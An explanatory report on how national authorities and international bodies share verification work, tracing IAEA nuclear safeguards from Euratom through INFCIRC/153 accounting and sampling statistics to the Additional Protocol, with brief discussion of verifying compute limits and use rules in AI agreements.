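# National authorities in international verification, from nuclear accounting to rules on AI use

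## Why international agreements rely on national authorities

International agreements on dangerous technology are promises between governments. Most of the daily work of keeping them happens inside each state, through its domestic layer, meaning the laws, agencies, records and penalties it uses to carry out the agreement. An international body then checks that work, with powers that vary considerably between agreements.

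The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has operated in Vienna since 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the state. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that safeguards now reach nearly every country.

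The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It gathers data on the world's chemical industry and inspects plants. It deals with each party to the convention through a National Authority, which the party must name as its link with the organisation.

UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's members, records each state's laws and enforcement measures in a table called the 1540 matrix, but the resolution gives it no power to carry out inspections.

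A treaty binds the states that join it, but uranium, chemical plants and AI systems are mostly in the hands of companies and individuals, who are not parties to it. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains how a treaty can still affect what companies do. It concerns companies that mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction under the sponsorship of a state. The judges reasoned that the treaty's rules reach such a company only through domestic law. The treaty obliges the state, and the state uses its power over its own companies to make them comply. The state owes what lawyers call due diligence, which means adopting suitable measures and doing its utmost to make them work. It is responsible for its own failure to do so, not for every breach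 by a company.

The same reasoning applies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers private enterprises as well as government facilities. The OPCW gives this as a reason why national measures matter so much. According to the statement of purposes on the legal database Indian Kanoon, India's chemical weapons law had to provide for collecting data continuously and by set deadlines from industrial units "scattered all over the country". The OPCW, based in The Hague, could not do this itself for every member state.

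### What the state does at home

The work starts with legislation. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), even a country with no chemical weapons and no plant to declare needs, at minimum, legal definitions, controls on toxic chemicals with reporting of imports and exports, prohibitions, penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad, a power to issue detailed regulations, and a National Authority. The next step is licensing, which requires firms to get permission before they handle or ship controlled goods, so the state learns who has them. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that helps governments draft such laws free of charge, says parties to the convention should require licences for transfers of the listed chemicals.

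Licensed firms keep records and report their figures to the national authority, which should check them before sending them abroad. The OPCW advises National Authorities to do this by comparing information from different sources and finding discrepancies in firms' reports. The nuclear equivalent is the state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC), which every comprehensive safeguards agreement requires. The office that runs it is the safeguards authority.

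The state then inspects facilities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists national inspections, audits and independent measurements among the controls of a state system, so a nuclear plant may receive inspectors from both its own government and the agency. Similarly, *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), describes chemical plants that are subject to both the state's reporting rules and OPCW inspection. If an inspector finds an offence, the state must be able to punish it, and Resolution 1540 explicitly requires criminal or civil penalties for breaches of export controls.

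Last, the state sends the international body a declaration, which is its formal report of materials, sites or activities. By then the figures have passed through a company's clerks and at least one government office, and the international body sees only the final report unless it has its own ways of getting information.

### Three ways in which enforcement fails

A state may be unable to enforce the rules, may choose not to enforce them against its own firms, or may break them itself. These failures need quite different remedies, and treating them as one problem causes much confusion.

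International bodies discuss inability more openly than other kinds of failure. Resolution 1540 acknowledges that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to carry it out, and invites others to help them. The OPCW explains that a National Authority can consist of just one or two people inside a ministry if the country has little chemical industry. An office that small may well be able to oversee a handful of importers, but it would struggle with a smuggling network. Money, training and model laws all help somewhat.

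A government with the necessary staff and laws may still let a company off because it brings in jobs, revenue or an advantage over a rival. AI gives governments an obvious reason to do this. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that even a state confident of its own regulation faces economic and military pressure to pursue more advanced systems, and that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

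Nuclear safeguards address cheating by the state itself. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives their objective as the timely detection of diversion, meaning the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. The amounts that matter are those large enough that, if they went missing, the state could be using them to make a bomb.

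A strong national authority is, almost by definition, able to carry out an agreement, but its competence may hide a government's unwillingness to comply. A competent office produces sound regulations, tidy records and punctual declarations even if it never brings a case against a favoured firm, and an outsider who grades the paperwork will rate it highly. Where the government itself is the violator, officials who know where every kilogram is, and what foreign inspectors usually ask to see, are the people best placed to prepare a consistent false account. Technical skill is therefore not evidence of honesty, and the standard nuclear agreement allows for this. It requires the IAEA to take account of the "technical effectiveness" of the state system and also to make its own measurements and observations.

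Even an honest and capable state needs outside checking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes domestic rules for AI companies that can assure a government that no company is secretly training a dangerous system on its territory, but rival states still have only that government's word. Barnett points out that even a state that faithfully tracks all its own AI chips must enable other states to confirm it. An agreement that does not rest on trust therefore needs verification mechanisms, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as processes or tools that give one party more confidence in another's compliance, usually by detecting violations.

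### What a check can establish

A state's declaration is correct if it accurately describes the types and quantities of material declared, and complete if it includes all the material the state should have declared. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of some of the agency's member states, affirmed that the agency has the right and the duty to check that declarations are both correct and complete.

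Suppose a government declares a storeroom containing forty kilograms of uranium, and inspectors find exactly that amount. They have shown that the declaration is correct, but it would still be incomplete if the country had another storeroom that nobody mentioned. Checking completeness means searching for places that are on no list, which inspectors cannot do by weighing and counting material at known places. The IAEA observes that it needs a broader range of information, more access, and an evaluation of the state as a whole as well as its individual facilities. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement based on a 1997 model, exists largely to provide that information and access.

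A parliament may adopt a law that no agency enforces, and a law that is enforced may still fail to prevent harm. Resolution 1540 does not separate these issues when it requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws". The ITLOS opinion is more careful. It quotes an earlier judgment of the International Court of Justice, under which due diligence requires suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and it accepts that a diligent state cannot guarantee that no harm will occur. The opinion adds that measures once considered diligent enough may become inadequate as knowledge advances, and that riskier activities require greater diligence.

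The text of a statute proves that a country has adopted a rule. Evidence of enforcement would include licences refused, plants visited and fines collected, though such numbers mislead easily, since a year without prosecutions may mean that companies obeyed or that prosecutors did nothing. The effect of a rule is harder still to show, because a prevented disaster leaves no record and a rule that everyone obeys may be aimed at the wrong thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concentrates on checking compliance with technical rules, and describes writing effective ones as an important area of ongoing and future work.

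### Five ways of checking

Reading countries' laws is the cheapest method, and it can cover every country at once without permission to enter. It reveals gaps in legislation, and so identifies some of the states that cannot enforce the rules, but it shows only which laws a state has adopted.

The international body checks declarations for late, missing or inconsistent figures. The IAEA uses the word "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within an operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either and what inspectors observe. It also tells each state twice a year about delays in its reporting. These checks tend to reveal clerical mistakes but may miss a careful lie, because a dishonest state can adjust the records and the report to match.

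**Comparing paired reports.** Two parties to one transaction, such as an exporter and an importer, report it separately, and someone compares the reports. Every quarter the IAEA sends states a list of foreign shipments and receipts of nuclear material for which it has found no match. The list omits amounts below about 0.002 of a "significant quantity", the agency's unit for the amount of material that could conceivably be enough for a bomb. Two governments would have to file matching false reports to defeat the comparison. The method is weaker for material that never crosses a border because, although the agency matches domestic transfers too, both reports come from the same state.

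An independent measurement is an observation or test that the international body makes itself, without relying on the state's figures. IAEA staff weigh and assay material with agency-approved equipment, put seals on it, and analyse samples in the agency's laboratories. They need not repeat all of the national inspectors' work. The IAEA mentions checking a random sample of their findings, which saves labour and still leaves the state unsure which of its claims the agency will test.

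Some instruments send back data unattended, but a visitor can also open doors, read the original records and notice a building that is not on the plan. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for extensive visits through challenge inspections, which the Indian statement of purposes on Indian Kanoon describes as inspections at short notice of "any facility or location". A refusal is also informative. The IAEA lists denied or restricted access as an example of a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that might point to diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion.

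None of these methods directly examines an official's decision not to act against a company. Measurements and visits avoid this problem because an inspector can discover that material is missing without reading case files, whatever the national prosecutor did about it. This works only where the rule concerns something an inspector can find and count.

### Limits on computing power and rules on use

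Some rules for AI meet that condition much better than others. A compute limit caps the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It can restrict either the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or the number per second (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the total. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

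A use obligation is a rule on what AI systems may be used for or must refuse to do. For example, a system may be required to refuse to help anyone develop a biological weapon. The obligation applies every time someone runs the system, however little computing power that takes.

Computing power is a popular basis for AI treaties partly because others can find the chips, keep them from a buyer, and count them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Scher and colleagues add that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. An inspector with a list of chips is in a similar position to one with a list of uranium stores, and faces almost the same question of whether anything was left undeclared.

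AI use is harder to monitor from abroad than training. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Foreign inspectors would have to track small clusters everywhere and either detect forbidden tasks or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Few governments would welcome inspectors into that much of their countries' commercial and private life. A national regulator already has legal authority over the companies on its territory, though little reach beyond the border, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Some treaty designs therefore divide the work between international and national authorities. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put training under international verification and keep current AI applications available, which in practice leaves most rules about using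 them to each government.

The division is not strict. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers mass deployment as well as development, if it occupies thousands of chips for months, so an international body might check some use obligations at the largest data centres. The computing power needed for a given level of ability also falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected by Barnett. A fixed ceiling on training would therefore allow steadily more capable systems, and more would depend on the rules for their use.

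## Nuclear accounting by states and its verification, 1957 to 1990

Nuclear safeguards are the oldest of these arrangements, and governments argued for about fifteen years over who should do what. Most of the argument concerned Western Europe, where six countries had their own inspectorate before the IAEA carried out its first inspection.

### Euratom and self-inspection

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) began work in 1958 with Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany as members. According to the IAEA's summary, its treaty makes the European Commission responsible for ensuring that users of nuclear material do not divert it from the uses they have declared. IAEA safeguards must also guard against diversion by governments.

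In the same year the United States agreed to help Euratom's six member states build nuclear power plants with a total capacity of 1,000 megawatts, and to let Euratom do the inspecting. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes the alarm this caused at the agency in Vienna. Sterling Cole, its first Director General, protested by telegram to President Eisenhower. The American member of the agency's board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, supported Cole at a meeting in Washington that June. The objection was that if Euratom could inspect itself, other regions might form their own atomic organisations to keep international inspectors out.

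Cole and Strauss lost because the State Department and the President wanted above all to tie West Germany into a stable Western Europe, and because Euratom had a working system of inspection while the IAEA had none. The agreement did commit Euratom to consult the agency about making the two systems "reasonably compatible". Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, describes the language that negotiators added to soften the conflict as hortatory, meaning unenforceable. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, says self-inspection burdened the agency for many years. Fischer thinks the worst damage was indirect, because the Soviet Union now had no view of West Germany's nuclear industry, which it distrusted most, and so had no reason to help build up the IAEA's inspections. It sided with India and other critics of safeguards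 until 1963.

The term "self-inspection" was slightly unfair to Euratom. Its inspectors worked for all six member governments, so the owners of a German plant had little reason to expect an inspector to overlook missing plutonium for West Germany's sake. The criticism was stronger when applied to the six governments as a group, because they shared an interest in protecting their industries from foreign interference and nobody outside the group could check their accounts.

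Like the Europeans, other countries wanted inspectors they knew. In the 1960s the United States began to insist that IAEA inspectors replace American ones in checking the reactors and fuel it had supplied abroad. According to Fischer, every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, and an IAEA inspector might be a citizen of a hostile state.

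### Bookkeepers and outside accountants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty reopened the question, because it needed a way to check that countries without nuclear weapons were not making them. *The IAEA-EURATOM Safeguards Relationship in Practice* (Howlett, 1990) describes the issue from then on as which organisation should have primary responsibility in Western Europe. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy objected, partly because some inspectors could be Soviet nationals.

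*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006), by the US negotiator George Bunn, describes how the two sides resolved this disagreement. The first American draft, in 1965, asked for "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards", a phrase vague enough to include Euratom. A deputy director of the US arms control agency then suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a corporation's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like the outside accountants who check the books from time to time. The Euratom countries could not agree on this either, and the next American draft left inspection out.

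The final text came from informal talks in Geneva between two members each of the American and Soviet delegations, neither of which had authority to change its position. The four agreed on a draft, which the Americans reported to Washington as a Soviet proposal and the Soviets reported to Moscow as an American one. It let states conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The phrase "together with other States" referred to Euratom, which the treaty does not name.

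The accounting analogy left open how the IAEA should verify a state's accounts. An outside accountant can confirm that a company has sound bookkeeping procedures and follows them, or can count the stock in the warehouse. The IAEA's board gave this question, among many others, to a Safeguards Committee. The committee brought together about 50 member states for 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016).

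Japan proposed a weaker audit, in which the agency would verify only "the implementation of the control of nuclear materials by the State". Inspectors could then have confirmed that a national office existed and did its job without weighing any plutonium. The committee refused. It decided that the agency would verify the "findings" of the state's system, meaning its actual figures, and, at the insistence of the United States, the Soviet Union and others, would also take its own measurements. This was the decisive point in the negotiation, because it meant that the state keeps the accounts but the agency does not have to accept them.

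Japan and the Euratom countries gained three concessions in exchange. Safeguards would apply only to nuclear material, whereas some earlier agreements had also covered plant and equipment. On routine visits, inspectors would go only to "strategic points" fixed in advance. Inspection would be lighter where the national or regional system was competent.

Euratom's members still wanted more concessions. They had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they knew what they were accepting. According to Fischer, their ministers instructed the negotiators to offer the IAEA no more than "spot checks" on Euratom's work. The agency found this unacceptable. Talks opened in November 1971, and after seven rounds the two sides agreed on a text, which they signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Each organisation would apply its own safeguards, and Euratom's inspectors would spend more days at every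 plant than the agency's. Japan obtained similar terms, on condition that it set up a national system as technically effective and independent as Euratom's.

The agency's negotiators maintained that the reasons for these special terms were purely technical and organisational. Fischer, who had worked in the IAEA's external relations division at the time, later called that "a convenient fiction" because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified without the terms. He is surely right about the motive, but that does not make the terms technically unsound. The condition imposed on Japan had a real effect, since it made a privilege depend on a standard that someone could check. The European agreement took effect only in February 1977, and disputes over particular plants went on for two more years. By then the inspectorates had found a practical solution in "joint teams", which the European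 Commission (1979) mentions among the "delicate compromises" of those years. Work-sharing with regional systems has grown since.

### What INFCIRC/153 requires

The committee produced a model agreement of 116 paragraphs, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), commonly known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Four of its paragraphs govern the relation between the agency and the state system.

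Under the basic bargain in paragraph 7, the state must run an accounting system, and the agency must verify its findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations", while taking "due account" of the system's technical effectiveness. Because the standard is technical, the agency assesses whether the scales are accurate and the reports are prompt, and has no mandate to reward a government for being trustworthy.

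Paragraph 31 adds that the agency shall make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication of its work. A government that wants to limit inspections can cite this paragraph, while an inspector who wants to reweigh a container can cite paragraph 7, which provides for independent measurements. The two paragraphs are compatible because paragraph 31 rules out only unnecessary duplication, and the agency has to repeat some of the state's work for its independent measurements to be useful.

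Paragraph 32 lists what a state system must contain. The system needs a way to measure the material that a plant receives, produces, ships, loses or holds in stock, and to estimate how accurate those measurements are. It also needs procedures for taking stock, investigating differences between what one plant sends and another receives, and estimating unmeasured material, such as residue in pipes. Records and reports must show the stock in each part of a plant and every change in it. The state must also report to the agency and make sure that operators follow the procedures correctly.

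Paragraph 81 lists what the agency considers when it decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect a plant. Sub-paragraph (b) concerns the quality of the state's system, and most of it describes things an inspector can observe: whether the state has put the measures in paragraph 32 into practice, whether its reports arrive on time and agree with the agency's own verification, and how much material is unaccounted for and how accurately the state knows that amount. The sub-paragraph also mentions the extent to which plant operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system. If the people who run a plant also write the national accounts for it, the accounts only repeat what the operator claims. Fischer explained in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* (1973) that, in the European case, the criterion obliged the agency to consider how far Euratom could verify the operators' accounts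 impartially.

All this moves the inspection effort up or down beneath a ceiling, which INFCIRC/153 sets by formula. The unit is the "effective kilogram". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one, while enriched uranium counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so that 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% comes to 4. At a plant that processes plutonium, the maximum routine inspection in a year is

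30 × √E person-days,

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. The ceiling is never less than 450 person-days. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to about 849 person-days of inspection, or not quite three inspector-years. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large has a ceiling only twice as high, and the permitted inspection per kilogram falls as plants grow.

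### What a good state system was worth

In the mid-1970s the agency tried to define more precisely how much credit a state could earn. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material* distinguishes two levels of assurance. At level I, the usual one, the state checks that operators can account for their material and may occasionally test their performance. At level II, the state continuously verifies that the accounting has been effective, much as the agency does. Euratom worked at level II.

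A state that maintained level II assurance could expect the agency to verify its stocks less often and to accept a larger minimum for the missing quantity that the agency had to be able to detect. If the state's system fell short, the agency could raise its effort again, up to what it applied in level I countries. The agency could not pass responsibility for detecting diversion to the state, however good the state's work was.

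A definition quoted in the same article points to a difficulty in this scheme. A group of experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 had defined a state system as directed against diversion "by operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". Excellent national inspection is therefore a good reason to worry less about theft, but not about the government itself. Euratom could claim more credit than a single state here, since a cheating government would have had to deceive or recruit a body that also answered to its neighbours. According to the article, nobody had quantified how stricter national standards would improve the agency's own conclusions, so the discount was negotiated.

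It was harder to keep the accounts independent where the state owned the plants, and the article recommends a clear boundary between the people who run a plant and those responsible for its material accounts. It was easier to give national officials the skills they needed, and the United States ran training courses for them in cooperation with the agency. The proceedings of the 1983 course, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*, describe three weeks in which participants practised measuring uranium, toured a fuel factory and heard lectures on statistical sampling and typical IAEA inspection procedures. The participants came from Sweden, Canada, Australia, Libya, Pakistan and Iraq.

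### How the accounts work

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear accounting to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of vast differences. The most important one for this report is that a plant can only measure its plutonium, so it cannot get an exact figure as a bank can by counting its money.

The agency first divides each plant into material balance areas, using design information that the state supplies. Each area is a part of a plant, or sometimes a whole plant, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and can determine the stock inside when necessary. A fuel factory might have one area for the store where drums of uranium powder arrive, another for the workshop that turns powder into fuel, and a third for finished fuel. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss but require more measurements. A state can ask for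 a special area around a process step that contains commercial secrets.

Within each area, the operator weighs and analyses material at fixed places called key measurement points, and records it in batches. The records must give each batch's identity, weight, composition, and origin or destination. The state must ensure that these records are kept for at least five years.

When stock changes, the state sends the agency an inventory change report. Changes include receipts, shipments, plutonium produced in a reactor, accidental losses, and waste that the operator has measured and discarded. Reports are due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change took place, so the agency may not learn of a delivery on the first of the month for about two months, even if the state reports on time.

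Both the state and the agency can add these changes to the last stocktake to calculate at any time how much material should be in the area, a figure called the book inventory. The agency sends the state its own version every six months so that they can find out early if their ledgers differ.

When one plant ships nuclear material to another, both plants measure it. If the shipper records a container as 20.00 kg and the receiver measures 19.94 kg, the 0.06 kg gap is called a shipper/receiver difference, and the state needs a procedure for evaluating it. A single such difference is probably measurement error. Repeated shortfalls mean that either one plant's scale is biased or material is disappearing in transit.

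At intervals the operator stops to take a physical inventory, measuring or estimating every batch present. The state then has 30 days to send a material balance report. The report starts with the previous physical inventory, adds increases, subtracts decreases, adjusts for shipper/receiver differences, and compares the result with the new inventory. Its last line gives the difference, called material unaccounted for (MUF).

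### Material unaccounted for

Leaving the smaller adjustments aside, the calculation is:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Here is an invented year at a plant that processes plutonium.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 300.0 |
| Receipts | + 800.0 |
| Shipments | − 790.0 |
| Book inventory | 310.0 |
| Closing inventory, as measured | − 308.4 |
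| MUF | 1.6 |

If a plant's books show 310.0 kg of plutonium and the operator finds 308.4 kg, the missing 1.6 kg is called material unaccounted for (MUF). It may be stuck inside pipes, it may reflect an error in measuring a solution, or it may have been stolen. MUF can also be negative, when the operator finds more plutonium than the books show even though none has been created.

Whether 1.6 kg should worry anyone depends on how accurate the measurements are. If the receipts are uncertain by 1%, that alone is 8 kg, which is the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium. The other three figures have errors too. If each is also uncertain by 1%, and the errors are independent of each other, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

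√(3.0² + 8.0² + 7.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 12 kg

So a MUF of 1.6 kg is unremarkable at this plant, and a MUF of zero would be no better evidence that no material had been diverted. Statisticians usually treat a figure as a sign of something real only if it exceeds twice its uncertainty. By that standard, a loss would have to reach about 24 kg, or three significant quantities, to be clearly distinguishable from measurement error.

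The negotiators knew about this problem. Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the agency's technical conclusion states, for each material balance area, the amount of material unaccounted for over a period and "the limits of accuracy of the amounts stated". INFCIRC/153 does not require the agency to conclude from its accountancy that a state has no bomb.

Better measurement can reduce the amount of nuclear material left unaccounted for. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors spent part of the summer at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, which was dissolving ten tons of used reactor fuel. It was the agency's first inspection of such a plant, and Fischer reports that the material unaccounted for came to less than 0.3% of the throughput. For 800 kg of plutonium, the same fraction would be at most 2.4 kg. The result is encouraging, but a small percentage can still be a large amount at a large plant.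 At a plant ten times as big, 0.3% would be 24 kg, while the amount needed for a weapon would be the same.

The other remedy is to take stock more often or to draw smaller balance areas. The agency's article on state systems describes this as the only remedy available when measurements cannot be improved. If the invented plant took stock every month, only about 67 kg would arrive in each period, with an uncertainty of 0.7 kg. The combined uncertainty would fall from 12 kg to a little over 4 kg, and nearly all of it would then come from measuring the 300 kg of stock at the beginning and end of the month. Smaller areas would reduce the uncertainty from measuring stock as well. A thief could still take a little each month, and every extra stocktake interrupts production and takes up inspectors' time.

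### Remeasuring a sample

Everything so far assumes that the operator reports honestly. If the government removes 8 kg of plutonium from the plant and the operator still reports a closing inventory of 308.4 kg, when only 300.4 kg is there, the material balance report will still show a MUF of 1.6 kg. MUF can reveal a careless loss or a clumsy theft, but anyone who controls the books can set it to any value.

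For this the agency needs its independent measurements. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then go to the store and remeasure some of the containers. They do not have to measure them all. Let N be the number of items on the list, d the number that the operator has falsified, and n the number that inspectors choose at random. Any given false item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. For all d of them to escape, the probability is approximately

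(1 − n/N)^d

If inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing every false item, they set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For example, if a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, the state must empty four of them to obtain 8 kg, so d is 4. If the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing all four, β is 0.1, and n is 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 43.8. Inspectors round up and measure 44 containers.

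The formula is an approximation, because each container inspectors draw changes the odds for the next. An exact calculation also gives 44, since the chance of missing all four fakes is 9.4% with 44 containers and just above 10% with 43. A later check of the agency's statistical methods, *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in cases that matter for safeguards.

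The choice of d, the assumed number of falsified items, matters more than the rounding. The agency does not know how many items a state has falsified, so it calculates how many would be needed to make up a significant quantity. It assumes that the state empties as few containers as possible, since a few fakes are harder to find than many. The number of containers inspectors must measure therefore depends on how much each one holds. If each held 8 kg, d would be 1 and inspectors would have to measure 90 out of 100.

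The usual formula assumes that every item in a group contains the same weight. Jaech and Donoho, two statisticians at the agency, pointed out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (1989) that this is generally untrue to some extent. A state that wanted 8 kg would begin with the fullest containers. They examined how far this lowers the chance of detection and how inspectors might change the sample to allow for it.

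A state could also obtain 8 kg by taking 0.2 kg from each of forty containers, without emptying any of them. With forty false items the formula requires a sample of only 6, but the instrument must be able to detect that a container is short by a tenth, rather than only that its plutonium is gone. Inspectors therefore need a quick test on many items to find gross fakes and an accurate test on a few to find small shortfalls. Jaech's *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode* gives the sample sizes that the agency used in planning for different kinds of instrument.

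Sampling does not work if the operator can guess which containers the inspectors will pick, so the choice has to be random. For the same reason, INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to make some routine inspections without notice. It also allows the state to send officials with the inspectors, provided they cause no delay.

Sampling made the compromise with Euratom workable as well as diplomatic. Euratom already required operators to hand over samples of the material flowing through their plants. The IAEA could take duplicates of a proportion of these and analyse them itself, which tested both the operator's figures and Euratom's. Fischer wrote of a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. The thin layer was enough only if the agency could verify both sets of measurements and all the samples were truly random. Fischer was describing the design, and daily practice was less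 tidy. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes an "observation regime" at some types of plant, in which Euratom's staff inspected while the agency's staff watched. An inspector who watches a measurement closely gains some independent evidence, but less than one who chooses the container and brings the instrument.

At some sites, inspectors could supplement accountancy with seals and cameras. Most reactors handle fuel as separate assemblies that inspectors can count, and many open the reactor vessel only about once a year. An inspector can seal the vessel, leave an automatic camera to record the refuelling, and return to check that the seal is intact. Verification is harder at sites where plutonium and uranium flow as liquid, gas or powder.

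### The assumption about declared material

These methods test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because N in the sampling formula includes only the items on the state's list and MUF covers only material that has entered the accounts.

Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. On routine inspections, however, inspectors could go only to agreed strategic points in declared plants and look at the records. To go elsewhere, the agency needed a special inspection, for which it had to consult the state and obtain its agreement, or else persuade the Board of Governors that the matter was urgent and essential. It also needed a reason to request one, which the accounts of declared plants were unlikely to provide.

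This was a sensible bet in 1970 because, as Bunn recalls, only a few countries then had the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. For most of the others, the obvious way to get a bomb was to use a large civilian plant that the agency already knew about. The negotiators were far more worried about West Germany's declared industry than about hidden factories in poorer countries. The governments that had to accept inspectors also preferred a system that went no further than necessary.

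In practice, the obligation narrowed further. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that their role was "limited to verifying only materials declared". *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) points out that this contradicted the plain language of INFCIRC/153. The US government commissioned a detailed history of the negotiations to establish what the drafters had meant. It classified the history, completed in 1984, as confidential and released it only in 1996. By then inspectors had learned, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them while its comprehensive safeguards agreement was in force, and the agency was drafting what became the Additional Protocol.

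## How the IAEA judges state systems, 1991 to 2026

### Iraq and the search for undeclared material

In its annual report for 1990, the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the nuclear material under its safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. It had published much the same paragraph every year since 1979. The paragraph covered only material that the agency knew about, and in 1991 inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution discovered extensive nuclear work in Iraq that the agency had not known about. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* lists what the government had tried to conceal: uranium enrichment by electromagnets, gas centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods, and laboratory-scale plutonium separation. By one estimate, Iraq could have had a nuclear weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had interrupted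 it.

Iraq had left this work out of its declarations, so better accounting would not have helped. In its report for 1991, the agency admitted that a state could break its agreement undetected, particularly at undeclared sites.

North Korea was a partial exception. When the agency checked the country's first declaration in 1992, its measurements indicated that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared, and American satellite pictures pointed to a hidden store of nuclear waste. Measurements can therefore expose an incomplete declaration if the hidden activity leaves traces in a declared plant. But the agency found this discrepancy through its own measurements, and had to ask for access to further sites to investigate it.

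Special inspections allowed the agency to look beyond declared locations, but according to Mayhew it had formally used them only three times before 1992, always at declared locations. Programme 93+2, a review that began in 1993, sorted possible improvements into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal authority. The Board of Governors approved the first group in June 1995 and the second in May 1997, as the Model Additional Protocol.

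Environmental sampling is one technique that needed no new authority. An inspector wipes surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that analysts then compare the particles with what the declared process should produce. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only low-enriched fuel would need explaining, though the cause might be a mislabelled sample or contamination in the laboratory.

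The Additional Protocol requires a state to describe much that its nuclear accounts don't cover, including research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, certain kinds of manufacturing, uranium mines, the buildings on nuclear sites, exports of specified equipment, and plans for the next ten years. It also gives inspectors a wider right to visit places, known as complementary access. A government that wanted to hide an enrichment plant would now also have to hide the workshop that made the plant's parts and the research that preceded it, and keep its declarations consistent.

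### Accurate accounts, incomplete declarations

In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA found no indication that Syria had diverted declared nuclear material, and concluded that this material had remained in peaceful use. It also repeated its view that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. These findings are compatible because the conclusion about peaceful use covers only the material that Syria declared.

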